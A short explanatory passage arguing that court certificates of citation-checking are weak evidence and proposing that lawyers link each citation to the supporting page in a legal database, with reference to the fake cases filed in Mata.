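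A certificate may remind a lawyer to check and makes it harder to plead ignorance later. But like the signature on the brief, it is weak evidence that the lawyer checked, because nearly every lawyer will sign it when the court won't accept a brief without it, including those who mean to check and then run out of time. There seems to be no good comparison of invented citations in courts with and without such rules, so how many the rules prevent is unknown.

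A court could instead ask for something that is hard to produce without doing part of the check, such as a link from each citation to the decision in a legal database, with the page that supports the point. A clerk could then confirm in seconds that the case exists, but would still have to read the page to find out whether it supports the argument. Copies of the cited cases would not be enough, since the lawyers in *Mata* filed fake ones.
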